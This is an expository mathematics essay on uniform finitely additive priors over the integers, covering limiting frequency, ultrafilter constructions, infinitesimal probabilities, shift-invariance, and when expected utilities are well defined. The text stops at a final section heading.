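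Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, tries to say more using only comparisons. He calls a prior over the integers uniform if, within any finite set, each integer has the same conditional probability. He objects to giving any possible state probability 0, because a lottery ticket with the number 3 together with a million other tickets would then be worth no more than the first ticket alone. On his view the multiples of 3 are more probable than the multiples of 6, since they include all the multiples of 6 and infinitely many other numbers. But he argues that uniformity does not settle whether the multiples of 3 are more probable than the multiples of 19, because each set contains infinitely many numbers that the other lacks. Most people would say the multiples of 3 are, probably because they imagine counting.

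### Counting

Among the first million positive integers, 333,333 are multiples of 3 and 52,631 are multiples of 19. As we count further, the fractions approach 1/3 and 1/19. The *limiting frequency* of a set A, which mathematicians also call its natural or asymptotic density, is

d(A) = lim (number of members of A from 1 to n) / n, as n → ∞.

The even numbers have a limiting frequency of 1/2. Every finite set has a limiting frequency of 0, and so do the squares, since there are only 1,000 of them among the first million integers. Wenmackers and Horsten (2010), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, describe limiting frequency as taking a fair lottery with n tickets and letting n go to infinity.

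Not every set has a limiting frequency, however. Here is what happens if we count the integers that begin with the digit 1:

| n | integers up to n that begin with 1 | fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 19 | 11 | 0.579 |
| 99 | 11 | 0.111 |
| 199 | 111 | 0.558 |
| 999 | 111 | 0.111 |
| 1,999 | 1,111 | 0.556 |

The fraction falls to 1/9 just before each power of ten, then climbs to about 5/9, and repeats this forever. It has no limit, so counting does not assign this set a probability.

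The gaps also cause trouble for sets that have a limiting frequency. Let B contain the even numbers that begin with 1 and the odd numbers that begin with any other digit. B has a limiting frequency of 1/2, because it contains every other integer within each of these stretches. The even numbers also have a limiting frequency of 1/2. But the even numbers in B are those that begin with 1, and their fraction of the integers swings between about 1/18 and 5/18. The scientist could therefore assign a probability to each of two events but be unable to assign one to both happening.

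The frequencies also depend on the order in which we count. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié consider, for each n, the set of even numbers from 0 to 2n² and odd numbers from 1 to 2n + 1. As n grows, every nonnegative integer eventually enters the set, but the fraction of even numbers approaches 1. When n is 100, the set contains 10,001 even numbers and only 101 odd ones.

Ideally, a prior wouldn't depend on the order of the integers at all. In a fair lottery with finitely many tickets, swapping the numbers on the tickets doesn't change any probability. Wenmackers and Horsten conclude that we must give this up in the infinite case. If swapping numbers made no difference, the even and odd numbers would be equally probable, so each set would have probability 1/2. The three sets of numbers that leave remainders of 0, 1 and 2 when divided by 3 would also be equally probable, so the multiples of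 3 would have probability 1/3. But we can also renumber the tickets so that the even numbers become the multiples of 3 and the odd numbers become all the rest. The even numbers would then need probability 1/3 as well as 1/2. A prior can give all integers the same probability, but it can't also give two infinite sets the same probability whenever a renumbering would exchange them.

### A probability for every set

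We can give the integers that begin with 1 a probability by keeping all the limiting frequencies and extending them to the remaining sets. One proof that this is possible starts with gambles. Let f be a gamble with bounded payoffs, and let Aₙ(f) be its average payoff over the integers from 1 to n. If these averages converge, the value of f is their limit. If they don't, let p(f) be the largest number to which they come arbitrarily close infinitely often. For the gamble that pays 1 if the integer begins with 1 and 0 otherwise, p(f) is 5/9.

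The *Hahn–Banach theorem*, a standard result about linear functions, guarantees that there is a linear rule M that assigns a value to every bounded gamble f. This value is never above p(f), and it equals the limit of the averages whenever that limit exists. The theorem applies because p(f + g) is never more than p(f) + p(g), and because multiplying all payoffs by a positive number multiplies p by the same number.

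M is a mean. The gamble that always pays 1 has a value of 1, because all its averages are 1. If a gamble never pays more than 0, then p(f) is at most 0 and so is M(f), and by linearity a gamble that never pays less than 0 never has a negative value. M is also *shift-invariant*. If g is the gamble that pays on each integer k what f pays on k + 1, then

Aₙ(f) − Aₙ(g) = (f(1) − f(n + 1)) / n,

which approaches 0 because the payoffs are bounded. So f and g have the same value. Mathematicians call a mean with this property an *invariant mean*. Since we can treat events as gambles, M also gives us a finitely additive probability for every set of positive integers.

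The proof of the theorem shows where the arbitrariness comes from. It extends the rule one gamble at a time, and at each step more than one value may be possible. For the gamble on the first digit, any value from 1/9 to 5/9 is compatible with the values already assigned and with the ceiling p. Once we pick one, say 0.3, linearity fixes the value of every combination of this gamble with earlier ones, and we move on to the next gamble that still has no value.

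A *free ultrafilter* settles all these choices at once. It is a collection of sets of positive integers, which we can call "large". For any set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set that includes a large set is large, and no finite set is large. To get a probability, we start with the fractions from the table, one for every n. Either the n whose fraction is at most 1/2 form a large set, or the other n do. We keep the half of the interval from 0 to 1 that goes with the large set, cut it in half, and repeat. The intervals shrink to a single number, which is the probability. If the set {9, 99, 999, …} is large, the probability is 1/9, and if {19, 199, 1999, …} is large, it is 5/9.

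*On additive property of finitely additive measures* (2019) gives this construction of a *density measure*, a finitely additive probability on all sets that extends limiting frequency. The measure is additive because, for two sets with no members in common, the fraction for their union is the sum of their fractions at every n, so the same is true of the limits.

### Why nobody can write one down

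Both proofs use the axiom of choice, which allows us to pick one member from each of any number of nonempty sets without giving a rule for picking. *The uniform distributions puzzle* (Lauwers 2009) shows that some axiom of this kind is needed. The theorem covers every finitely additive probability that gives each integer probability 0, whether or not it is uniform in any further sense.

The proof starts with such a probability and uses it to sort infinite sets of integers into two classes. Let A be an infinite set with members n₀ < n₁ < n₂ < …. We colour the integers from n₀ to n₁ − 1 red, those from n₁ to n₂ − 1 blue, and so on, alternating. We call A *heavy* if the red integers have a probability of more than 1/2. Removing the smallest member of A and colouring the integers again swaps red and blue, except on finitely many integers, which have probability 0. So unless the red integers have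 a probability of exactly 1/2, exactly one of A and the reduced set is heavy. If that probability is exactly 1/2, Lauwers finds a heavy subset by removing other members of A. Every infinite set of integers therefore includes an infinite set that is heavy and an infinite set that is not.

Mathematicians call a collection that splits every infinite set in this way *non-Ramsey*. In 1970, Robert Solovay described a model of set theory that satisfies the usual Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and a weak axiom of choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the one before. Mathias later proved that this model contains no non-Ramsey collections, so in it no finitely additive probability gives every integer probability 0. Nobody can therefore write down a formula and prove from those axioms alone that it defines such a probability.

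Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) note in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* that we don't need the full axiom of choice, because a weaker principle guarantees that free ultrafilters exist. We could also drop the requirement that every set have a probability. Gardner and Price explicitly define a shift-invariant probability on the positive integers that gives the even numbers 1/2 but leaves some sets without a probability.

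Lauwers thinks existence proofs don't help a computer scientist, who could never implement such a distribution. He is right if she wants a program that returns a probability for any set she names. But if she only wants the probability of an even number, she doesn't have to choose an extension, because every extension of limiting frequency assigns the even numbers probability 1/2.

For other sets, she can ask which probabilities are possible. Kadane and O'Hagan give a test for this, which Schirokauer and Kadane also use. Suppose we have fixed the probabilities of some sets and want to extend them to all sets. Whenever every integer belongs to at least as many of the sets B₁, …, Bᵤ as of the sets A₁, …, Aₜ, the probabilities of the B's must add up to at least as much as those of the A's. Finite additivity requires this condition, and Kadane and O'Hagan prove that it is also sufficient. The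 test gives exact upper and lower limits for the probability of any set.

### Infinitely small probabilities

Many people find it odd that each ticket has a probability of 0 although one of them is certain to win. Wenmackers and Horsten avoid this by giving each ticket a probability that is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. Such numbers are called *infinitesimals*, and Abraham Robinson developed a rigorous theory of them in the 1960s.

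Their construction also uses a free ultrafilter, but it keeps the whole sequence of counts for each set instead of taking a limit. The sequence lists how many members the set has up to 1, up to 2, up to 3 and so on, and is treated as a single number. Two sequences stand for the same number if the set of positions where they agree belongs to the ultrafilter. For the set of all positive integers, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, …, and Wenmackers and Horsten call the corresponding number α. It is larger than every ordinary integer. For ticket 7 alone, the sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which agrees with the constant sequence 1, 1, 1, … after the first six positions, so it stands for the number 1. The probability of a set is its number divided by α, so each ticket has probability 1/α.

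A person who holds a million and one tickets now has a better chance than a person who holds only one, as Vallentyne wanted. In a sense, the probabilities of the single tickets also add up to 1, because the sum runs over a longer list with α terms, and α × 1/α = 1. This isn't countable additivity, since an ordinary infinite sum of infinitesimals has no defined value. If we round every infinitesimal probability to the nearest real number, we get a finitely additive probability that extends limiting frequency, and each ticket's probability goes from 1/α to 0. Wenmackers and Horsten use this to explain why the real-valued probabilities of the tickets don't add up to 1. Rounding introduces α errors of 1/α each, which add up to 1.

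This prior is not exactly shift-invariant. If we shift the set {1, 2, 3, …} by one place, we get {2, 3, 4, …}, which lacks ticket 1, so the probability falls by an infinitesimal amount, from 1 to 1 − 1/α. The same is true of any prior that gives every ticket some chance of winning, because if the two sets had the same probability, ticket 1 would have a probability of 0.

Adam Elga objected in 2004 that there are too many infinitesimals to choose from. If a ticket can have probability 1/α, why not half of that, or its square? Wenmackers and Horsten reply that α is not just any infinite number, since it represents the number of tickets. This answers the question about half of 1/α well, because α tickets with probability 1/(2α) each would add up to only 1/2. But α and the probabilities depend on which sets are large. If the set of even positions is large, the even numbers have probability exactly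 1/2. If the set of odd positions is large, their probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α), because a lottery with an odd number of tickets has one more odd ticket than even ones. Wenmackers and Horsten accept this, and say they see no reason to prefer one ultrafilter to another.

They also describe the differences between ultrafilters as infinitesimal. That is true of sets with a limiting frequency, but not of sets in general. For example, the integers that begin with 1 have a probability of exactly 1/9 if {9, 99, 999, …} is large, and infinitely close to 5/9 if {19, 199, 1999, …} is large. So the choice of ultrafilter can matter a great deal, even to someone who doesn't care about infinitesimals.

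### Three conditions of different strength

Returning to real-valued probabilities, how much does it settle to call one of them uniform? Schirokauer and Kadane compare three conditions on a finitely additive probability for all sets of positive integers:

- *Frequency*: every set that has a limiting frequency has that frequency as its probability.
- *Shift-invariance*: moving every member of a set by one place does not change its probability.
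- *Remainders*: for every m, each of the m possible remainders on division by m has probability 1/m.

They prove that frequency implies shift-invariance and that shift-invariance implies remainders, but that neither implication holds in reverse.

Shift-invariance easily implies remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3 form three sets that are shifts of each other, give or take an integer, so each must have probability 1/3. Proving that frequency implies shift-invariance is harder, because a shift must also preserve the probability of sets that have no limiting frequency. Schirokauer and Kadane first split such a set into its odd and even members, so that neither part contains two neighbouring integers. To each part they add integers from outside both the part and its shifted copy, until the combined set has a limiting frequency of 1/2. Shifting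 only the original part changes the count up to any n by at most 2, so the combined set still has a limiting frequency of 1/2. Since the added integers have not moved, the shifted part keeps its probability.

To show that a shift-invariant prior need not match a set's limiting frequency, they use the set made up of the runs 1; 4 and 5; 9, 10 and 11; 16 to 19; and so on, with n integers starting at each n². This set has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but its runs and the gaps between them both grow without limit. If we average over the runs alone and take a limit along an ultrafilter, the result is shift-invariant, because a shift by one place affects only the ends of each run. The resulting prior gives the set a probability of 1, whereas averaging over the gaps gives it a probability of 0.

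Shift-invariant priors that don't match limiting frequencies can also arise without such deliberate choices. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié take the Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of times a random event occurs, and let its mean n go to infinity. The limits are shift-invariant. But nearly all of the distribution's probability lies within a few multiples of √n of the mean, so some of the limits give a probability of 1 to a set of ever wider bands around 4, 16, 64 and so on, even though the set has a limiting frequency of 0. Kadane and Jin (2014), in *Uniform Distributions on the Integers*, find another example by recording how often a random walk visits each set of integers.

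The remainder condition is weaker still. Shift-invariance requires any set of integers whose gaps grow without limit to have probability 0. For any k, once finitely many integers are removed, the set doesn't overlap with its shifts by 1, 2, …, k − 1 places, so k times its probability can't exceed 1. But if the set includes infinitely many integers with each possible remainder, the remainder condition allows it to have probability 1.

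It still settles some questions, such as the one about primes. Apart from 2, 3 and 5, every prime leaves one of only eight remainders on division by 30, so the primes have a probability of at most 8/30. Dividing by 2,310 lowers this bound to 480/2,310, or about 0.21, and larger products of primes bring it as close to 0 as we like, so the primes must have probability 0. This argument no longer works if we impose the condition only when m is prime. *Prime Residue Class of Uniform Charges on the Integers* (Spece and Kadane, 2020) shows that the primes can then have any probability from 0 to 1/2.

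Even the frequency condition leaves some probabilities completely undetermined. Instead of averaging from 1 to n, we could average over the integers from 10 to 19, then 100 to 199, then 1,000 to 1,999, and so on. If a set has a limiting frequency, its frequency in these stretches approaches the same value. But every integer in these stretches begins with 1, so a limit of these averages gives the set of integers beginning with 1 a probability of 1. If we average over the stretches from 20 to 99, 200 to 999, and so on, that set has a probability of 0. Schirokauer and Kadane prove the same for a similar set whose share of the first n integers swings only between 1/2 and 2/3. They don't call any of the three conditions the correct one, and leave the choice to whoever needs a uniform distribution.

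Kerkvliet and Meester look for a stronger condition that would settle more cases. Suppose we number the members of a set C, which has a limiting frequency, as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep only those whose new number is in a set A. The probability of the remaining set must be the probability of C times the probability of A. For example, keeping every third even number leaves the multiples of 6, and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. They call this requirement *weak thinnability*. They also add two technical conditions, one of which is that A is at least as probable as B if A has at least as many members as B up to every point.

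Under these conditions, the probability that an integer begins with 1 can have only one value. We can calculate it by giving each integer k a weight of 1/k and comparing the totals. The weights from 1,000 to 1,999 add up to about ln 2, and those from 1,000 to 9,999 to about ln 10. The same is true for every other number of digits, so the probability is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.301. But the conditions don't settle the probability that the *number of digits* in the integer begins with a 1, because the weighted fractions again swing between 1/9 and 5/9.

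### Is the integer positive?

For the integers, shift-invariance is the natural condition to start with, because it does not require a starting point for counting. An unqualified *uniform prior over the integers* is a shift-invariant, finitely additive probability defined on all sets of integers. It gives every integer the same probability, which must be 0, so it is always diffuse.

It also limits the probabilities of other sets. Suppose that in every run of k consecutive integers, the fraction that belongs to A lies between a and b. Shifting A by 0, 1, …, k − 1 places gives k sets with the same probability as A, and each integer belongs to between ak and bk of them. The probability of A must therefore lie between a and b. For example, every run of 7 integers contains exactly one multiple of 7, so the multiples of 7 have probability 1/7 under every uniform prior.

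This argument doesn't determine the probability that the integer is positive, because a long run of integers can contain only positive integers or none at all, depending on where it lies. Shift-invariance doesn't determine it either, since a shift adds or removes only finitely many positive integers, and these have a probability of 0. If we average over the integers from 0 to n and take a limit along an ultrafilter, we get a uniform prior under which the integer is positive with probability 1, because n of the n + 1 integers are positive. If we average from −n to 0 instead, the probability is 0. Any mixture of these two priors is also a uniform prior, so the probability can be any number from 0 to 1. For example, it is 0.3 if we give the first prior a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.7.

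Many different priors over the integers therefore count as uniform. Averaging from −n to n gives the positive integers a probability of 1/2. We could guarantee this value by requiring that the prior stay the same when every integer changes its sign, but that is an additional assumption. Someone who offers even odds that the integer is positive is relying on it, because shift-invariance alone would also allow odds of a thousand to one.

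## Which expected utilities are well defined under a uniform prior over the integers?

Suppose we have chosen one of the many uniform priors and want the expected utility of a gamble that assigns a payoff to each integer. Multiplying each integer's probability by its payoff and adding the results gives 0 for every gamble. The blog post *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009) describes a method that sums over payoffs instead. It multiplies each possible payoff by the probability of the set of integers that yield it, then adds the results. A gamble that always yields 1 then has expected utility 1 × 1 = 1, and one that yields 3 on even integers and 5 on odd integers has expected utility 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 5 = 4. With a countably additive prior, both methods would give the same answer.

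A gamble is *simple* if it has only finitely many different payoffs. Finite additivity is enough to value every simple gamble, and the values of all other gambles have to be derived from the values of simple gambles.

### Bounded utility

Suppose a gamble pays the fractional part of n√2, which is 0.414 for n = 1, 0.828 for n = 2 and 0.243 for n = 3. No two integers have the same payoff, so each payoff has probability 0 and adding over payoffs gives 0 again. But rounding every payoff down to the nearest tenth leaves only ten payoffs. In any long enough run of integers, about a tenth of the original payoffs lie between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, wherever the run starts. Each of these ten bands therefore has probability 1/10 under every uniform prior, and the rounded gamble is worth 0.45. Rounding up instead gives 0.55, so the original gamble must be worth between 0.45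 and 0.55. Rounding to hundredths narrows the range to between 0.495 and 0.505, and ever finer rounding rules out every value except 1/2.

Rounding works for any bounded gamble and any finitely additive probability on all sets of integers. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013) note in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* that if two gambles never differ by more than ε, their expectations, if finite, can't differ by more than ε. Rounding a bounded gamble to within ε therefore gives a simple gamble, one with finitely many values, whose expectation is within ε of the original's. When utility is bounded, the probabilities of events determine the value of every gamble, as they do for a proper prior.

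A gamble that always pays something can still have an expected utility of 0. Consider the gamble that pays 1/(1 + |n|). It pays more than 1/1000 on only 1,997 integers, which together have probability 0, so it is worth at most 1/1000. The same reasoning works for any positive amount, so the gamble is worth 0. The blog post has a similar example, in which a process produces a 1 at time t with probability 1/2ᵗ and someone arrives at an unknown time. The chance of a 1 is positive at every time, but its average under a uniform prior is 0. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) describes the general pattern. A payoff can be certain to exceed c and yet, for any positive distance, have probability 1 of being within that distance of c. Its expected value is then exactly c. Someone who goes by expected utility would pay nothing for the gamble 1/(1 + |n|), which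 conflicts with some principles of dominance.

Each uniform prior gives every bounded gamble a value, but different uniform priors can give different values. A gamble that pays 1 if the integer is positive and 0 otherwise can have any value from 0 to 1, depending on the prior. Dubins and Margolies (1980) show in *Naturally Integrable Functions* that all uniform priors give a bounded gamble the same value if and only if its average payoff over a run of k consecutive integers approaches a single number as k grows, at the same rate wherever the run starts. A gamble that pays the fractional part of n√2, where n is the integer, meets this condition. The gamble on positive integers does not, because its average over even a very long run depends on where the run starts.

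### The Dunford–Schwartz integral

Let the utility v(n) be the number of times 2 divides n. For example, v(7) = 0, v(12) = 2 and v(80) = 4. (We can set v(0) = 0, since the payoff on one integer makes no difference.) This utility has no upper limit, so no simple gamble stays close to it on every integer. But large payoffs are improbable. Half of all integers are even, a quarter are multiples of 4, and the multiples of 1,024 have probability 1/1,024. If we cap v at 10, the resulting simple gamble differs from v only on the multiples of 2,048.

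The standard definition of the integral for a finitely additive probability makes use of this. Nelson Dunford and Jacob Schwartz gave a detailed treatment of it in 1958. Neri (2025), in *The pointwise ergodic theorem on finitely additive spaces*, states it for a general probability. For a prior on all sets of integers, a utility U is *integrable* if there is a sequence of gambles f₁, f₂, f₃, … such that:

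- *Simple functions*: each fₖ is simple.
- *Convergence in measure*: for every ε > 0, the probability that fₖ differs from U by more than ε approaches 0 as k grows.
- *Vanishing differences*: the expected value of |fₖ − fₘ| approaches 0 as k and m both grow.

The expected utility of U is then the limit of the expected values of the fₖ. This limit is always finite and doesn't depend on which sequence we use.

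Capping v at k gives a function fₖ that takes only k + 1 different values and differs from v with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. Since fₖ counts how many of the numbers 2, 4, …, 2ᵏ divide n, its expected value is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᵏ = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The expected difference between fₖ and a later fₘ is 1/2ᵏ − 1/2ᵐ, which approaches 0 as k and m grow. So v is integrable, with expected value 1. The calculation uses only the probabilities of remainders, so it holds under every uniform prior, and even under priors that satisfy the remainder condition but are not shift-invariant.

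We require fₖ to converge to U in measure, rather than on every integer, because under a diffuse prior we learn very little from what happens on each single integer. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (2025) gives an example of gambles on the nonnegative integers in which the kth gamble pays 0 on every integer above k. These gambles converge to 0 in measure, since each pays 0 except on finitely many integers, but their payoffs on any given integer may never converge.

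We need the third condition, the one on differences, because a large payoff can make up for a small probability. Let gₖ pay 2ᵏ on the multiples of 2ᵏ and nothing on the other integers. The probability that gₖ pays anything is 1/2ᵏ, so these gambles converge to 0 in measure, but each has an expected value of 1. Without the third condition, we could use this sequence to show that a gamble that always pays 0 is worth 1. The condition excludes the sequence because the expected absolute difference between gₖ and gₖ₊₁ is 1 for every k.

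A utility can therefore fail to be integrable in two ways. The first is that no sequence of simple gambles converges to it in measure. This happens with |n|, because the payoffs of any simple gamble lie below some bound B, and |n| is greater than B + 1 with probability 1. The second is that simple gambles converge to the utility in measure, but their expected values don't converge. An example is 2ᵛ⁽ⁿ⁾, the largest power of 2 that divides n. Capping the payoffs at 2ᵏ gives simple gambles that converge in measure, but their expected values are k/2 + 1, which grow without limit, and the differences between them don't vanish.

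### Worked examples

There is a quick way to calculate the expected value of any utility U whose values are nonnegative integers:

EU = P(U ≥ 1) + P(U ≥ 2) + P(U ≥ 3) + …

A payoff of 3 counts once in each of the first three terms of the sum. If we cap U at m, only the first m terms remain, and finite additivity is enough to justify the sum. Letting m grow gives the formula for U itself, though the result may be infinite. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) uses a version for payoffs that need not be whole numbers. The expected value of a nonnegative gamble is the area under the curve that gives, for each r, the probability of a payoff greater than r. If there are also losses, we calculate the same area for their size and subtract it.

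In the table, p is the probability that the integer is positive:

| utility of the integer n | probability that its absolute value is at least k | expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + \|n\|) | 0 for k = 1, 2, 3, … | 0 |
| n if n is a power of 2, otherwise 0 | 0 for k = 1, 2, 3, … | 0 |
| v(n), the number of times 2 divides n | 1/2ᵏ | 1 |
| 2 to the power v(n) | 1/k for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, … | ∞ |
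| \|n\| | 1 | ∞ |
| n if n is positive, otherwise 0 | p | 0 if p = 0, otherwise ∞ |
| n | 1 | ∞ if p = 1, −∞ if p = 0, otherwise undefined |

The payoffs on the powers of 2 are unbounded, but the gaps between those integers grow without limit, so together they have probability 0 under every uniform prior. The gamble therefore differs with probability 0 from one that always pays 0. We can use that constant gamble for every fₖ in the definition, so the integral is 0. The integral is also 0 if the gamble instead pays n on every prime n. For unbounded gambles, Schervish and colleagues allow expectations that differ from this integral, and the probabilities then no longer determine the value.

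In the row for v(n), the probability that v(n) + 1 equals m is 1/2ᵐ, the same as the probability that the St. Petersburg game lasts m tosses. A person with a uniform prior could therefore play the game by drawing an integer instead of tossing a coin. If the payoff is 2 to the power v(n) + 1, its expectation is infinite, and if it is 1.5 to that power, its expectation is 3, as it was for the coin. The uniform prior behaves like a proper prior here because the probabilities that v(n) is 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to 1, whereas the probabilities that |n| is 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to 0.

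An infinite expected utility can be meaningful. Schervish and colleagues interpret it as a willingness to buy the gamble at any finite price and a refusal to sell it at any finite price. But if the gains and the losses both have infinite expectations, the expected utility would be ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value. This happens for the utility n whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

Neri proves that an integrable function keeps its expected value when we relabel the states without changing any probabilities. No linear, shift-invariant rule can give n a finite value. Suppose one gave it the value x. The gamble that pays n + 1 is n shifted by one place, so it would also be worth x. But it pays 1 more on every integer, so it would have to be worth x + 1.

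Symmetry does not determine the expected utility x when each integer n has utility n. Replacing each integer by its negative pairs every gain with a loss of the same size. If this makes no difference, then x = −x, so x is 0. But reflecting the integers about 1/2 swaps 1 with 0, 2 with −1, and 3 with −2. If that makes no difference, then x = 1 − x, so x is 1/2. Doing one reflection after the other shifts every integer by one place, so shift invariance gives no reason to prefer either centre. Setting x to 0 treats the integer 0 as special, which a uniform prior was meant to avoid.

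### Which limit theorems fail

Ordinary probability theory handles infinite sums and limits with two theorems, which give conditions under which the expected values of a sequence of gambles converge to the expected value of its limit. The *monotone convergence theorem* applies if the gambles are nonnegative and increase toward the limit in every state. The *dominated convergence theorem* applies if the gambles converge in every state and their absolute values never exceed a single gamble with a finite expectation.

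The monotone and dominated convergence theorems both fail under every diffuse prior. Let fₖ pay 1 on the integers from −k to k and 0 elsewhere. As k grows, fₖ increases to the gamble that pays 1 on every integer. Each fₖ pays on only finitely many integers, so its expected value is 0, but the limit has an expected value of 1. This violates monotone convergence, and it also violates dominated convergence because no fₖ pays more than the constant gamble 1.

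The failure also affects ordinary questions in number theory. Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, ask how likely it is that no prime divides both of two positive integers drawn at random. The textbook answer is 6/π², or about 0.608. One argument for it starts with a gamble that pays 1 if 2 divides both integers, which has an expected value of 1/4. A gamble that pays 1 if 2 or 3 divides both is worth 1/3, and adding 5 raises the value to 0.36. As we include more primes, the values approach about 0.392, and the gambles increase to one that pays 1 whenever the integers share a prime factor. If monotone convergence held, that gamble would also be worth 0.392, and the probability that the integers are coprime would be 0.608.

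This last step is invalid under a prior that is only finitely additive. Lei and Kadane prove that the probability of a coprime pair is still 6/π² if the prior on pairs extends limiting frequency, but can be any number from 0 to 6/π² if the prior is only shift-invariant. There are arbitrarily large squares of pairs in which every pair has a common factor greater than 1, so a prior that averages over ever larger such squares gives coprime pairs a probability of 0. They also found that a 1992 proof by Abrams and Paris was incorrect because it treated limiting frequency as countably additive.

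Some limits still preserve expected values. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* includes a theorem for gambles that converge in measure and all stay within one fixed bound. If the limit is also bounded, it has an expected value, and the expected values of the gambles converge to it. The gambles that pay 1 from −k to k and 0 elsewhere satisfy these conditions. Their limit in measure is 0, even though they converge to 1 at each integer, and the theorem correctly gives the value 0. The fixed bound is essential because the gambles that pay 2ᵏ on multiples of 2ᵏ and 0 elsewhere converge to 0 in measure, but their expected values stay at 1.

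Expected values also lose part of their usual connection with long-run averages. Suppose we draw an integer and average a gamble's payoffs over the next 10 integers, the next 100, and so on. If the prior were countably additive and unchanged by shifts, Birkhoff's ergodic theorem would guarantee that these averages converge with probability 1. Neri shows that under a uniform prior they may not converge from any starting point. One example is the gamble that pays 1 on positive integers beginning with the digit 1. Wherever we start, the averages end up oscillating between about 1/9 and 5/9 forever.

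Neri proves that a weaker kind of convergence still holds. For any margin of error and any probability below 1, there is a length N such that, for every k, the averages over N, N + 1, …, N + k integers agree to within that margin with at least that probability. The gamble on the first digit meets this condition because a random integer is almost certain to be so far from the next change of first digit that the following N + k integers all pay 1 or all pay 0. The averages therefore agree exactly, but they are all 0 or all 1, even if the expected value of the gamble is 0.3.

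### Truncating utility

Capping a utility at k and then raising k gave the right answer for v. This works for every nonnegative utility, in the sense that the limit is the integral if the integral exists and infinity if it doesn't. *Topological duals of Banach function spaces* (2020) starts from a different definition, the highest value reachable with bounded functions whose absolute value never exceeds the utility, and then shows that raising the cap gives the same number. The two agree because a bounded function that is at most U and at most a constant B is also at most U capped at B, so its value can't be higher than that of the capped utility.

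We need to cap the values of U rather than cut off the integers. Suppose we keep U on the integers from −k to k and set it to 0 everywhere else. The resulting function is nonzero on only finitely many integers, so its expected value is 0 however large k is. This method would therefore give every utility an expected value of 0, even one that equals 1 everywhere. Under a proper prior, both methods would give the same answer for any nonnegative utility.

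Wakker uses truncation to distinguish finite expectations from infinite ones. A nonnegative utility has a finite expectation if, for every ε > 0, some cap leaves less than ε of expected utility above it. Capping v at 10 loses only 1/1,024 of a unit, so the capped utility gives almost exactly the right answer. For |n|, the expected utility above any cap is infinite. Capping |n| at a million gives an expected utility of a million, and capping it at a billion gives a billion, so the answer depends only on the cap.

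When a utility has no limit in either direction, we need one cap for gains and one for losses, and the answer may depend on how they grow relative to each other. Take the utility n, and suppose the integer is positive with probability 1/2. If we limit payoffs to the range from −k to k, the result pays k with probability 1/2 and −k with probability 1/2, give or take finitely many integers. Its expected value is 0 for every k. But other ranges are just as natural:

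| range of payoffs | expected value | limit as k grows |
|---|---|---|
| −k to k | 0 | 0 |
| −k to k + 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −k to k + 20 | 10 | 10 |
| −k to 2k | k/2 | ∞ |
| −2k to k | −k/2 | −∞ |

The first two ranges are centred at 0 and 1/2 and give the same values as the two reflections. Even if we always use the range from −k to k, the results don't behave like expected utilities, because the gamble n + 1 also gets the value 0, although it pays one unit more than n on every integer.

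If the gains and the losses both have finite expectations, the expected utility is well defined, and we get the same answer in the limit no matter how quickly we raise the cap on each. Suppose the utility is the number of times 2 divides n minus the number of times 3 divides n. The first number has an expected value of 1 and the second has an expected value of 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the expected utility is 1/2.

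### Where the utility is large

Whether a utility has a finite expectation depends on how much probability lies where the utility is large. How quickly it grows along the integers is a poor guide. The payoff of n on powers of 2 grows as fast as |n| on those integers but has an expectation of 0. If |U| has an expected value of m, then the probability that |U| is at least k can't be more than m/k, because a payoff of k with any higher probability would be worth more than m. This is a form of Chebyshev's inequality, and *Convergence in measure under Finite Additivity* (2012) relies on a version that doesn't need countable additivity. A finite expectation therefore requires the probability that |U| is at least k to approach 0 as k grows. This condition isn't sufficient, since 2 to the power v(n) meets it and has an infinite expectation.

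Suppose a utility tends to infinity in both directions on the integers. For any level k, only finitely many integers have a utility below k. A diffuse prior gives those integers a probability of 0, so the utility is at least k with probability 1, and the expected utility is at least k. This is true for every k, so the expected utility is infinite. The argument doesn't use shift-invariance, so it applies to every diffuse prior, uniform or not.

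Making the utility grow more slowly doesn't help. The square root of |n| has an infinite expectation, and so does ln(ln(|n| + 3)), which is still below 6 when n is 10¹⁰⁰. With an ordinary probability, we can always make the expectation of a given utility finite by choosing a prior that gives less weight to the high-stakes states. A diffuse prior doesn't allow this, because it puts all its probability outside any given finite set of integers.

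A utility doesn't have to tend to infinity for its expectation to be infinite. For example, if the utility of n is the number of different primes that divide n, it keeps returning to 1, because it equals 1 at every prime and there are infinitely many primes. But under a uniform prior, 2 divides n with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/3, and so on for every prime. The expected utility is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …, and this sum is infinite.

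Some gambles with infinite expectations can still be compared by their difference. If one option yields |n| and another yields |n| + v(n), both have infinite expected utility, but the second yields v(n) more, and this difference has an expected utility of 1. Wakker leaves preferences among gambles with infinite or undefined expectations to future research, but suggests that comparing them by the integral of their difference is better than an earlier attempt to extend preferences to them.

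Under a uniform prior, however, comparing gambles by their expected difference can conflict with the idea that shifting the integers doesn't matter. Suppose the integer n is positive with probability 1, and compare a gamble that pays |n| with one that pays |n + 1|. The second is the first shifted by one place, so both have the same probability of paying an amount in any given set. Yet the second pays exactly one unit more on every integer from 0 upward, so the expected difference is 1, and anyone using this method must prefer the second.

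## Do the probabilities of all events fix the value of every gamble?

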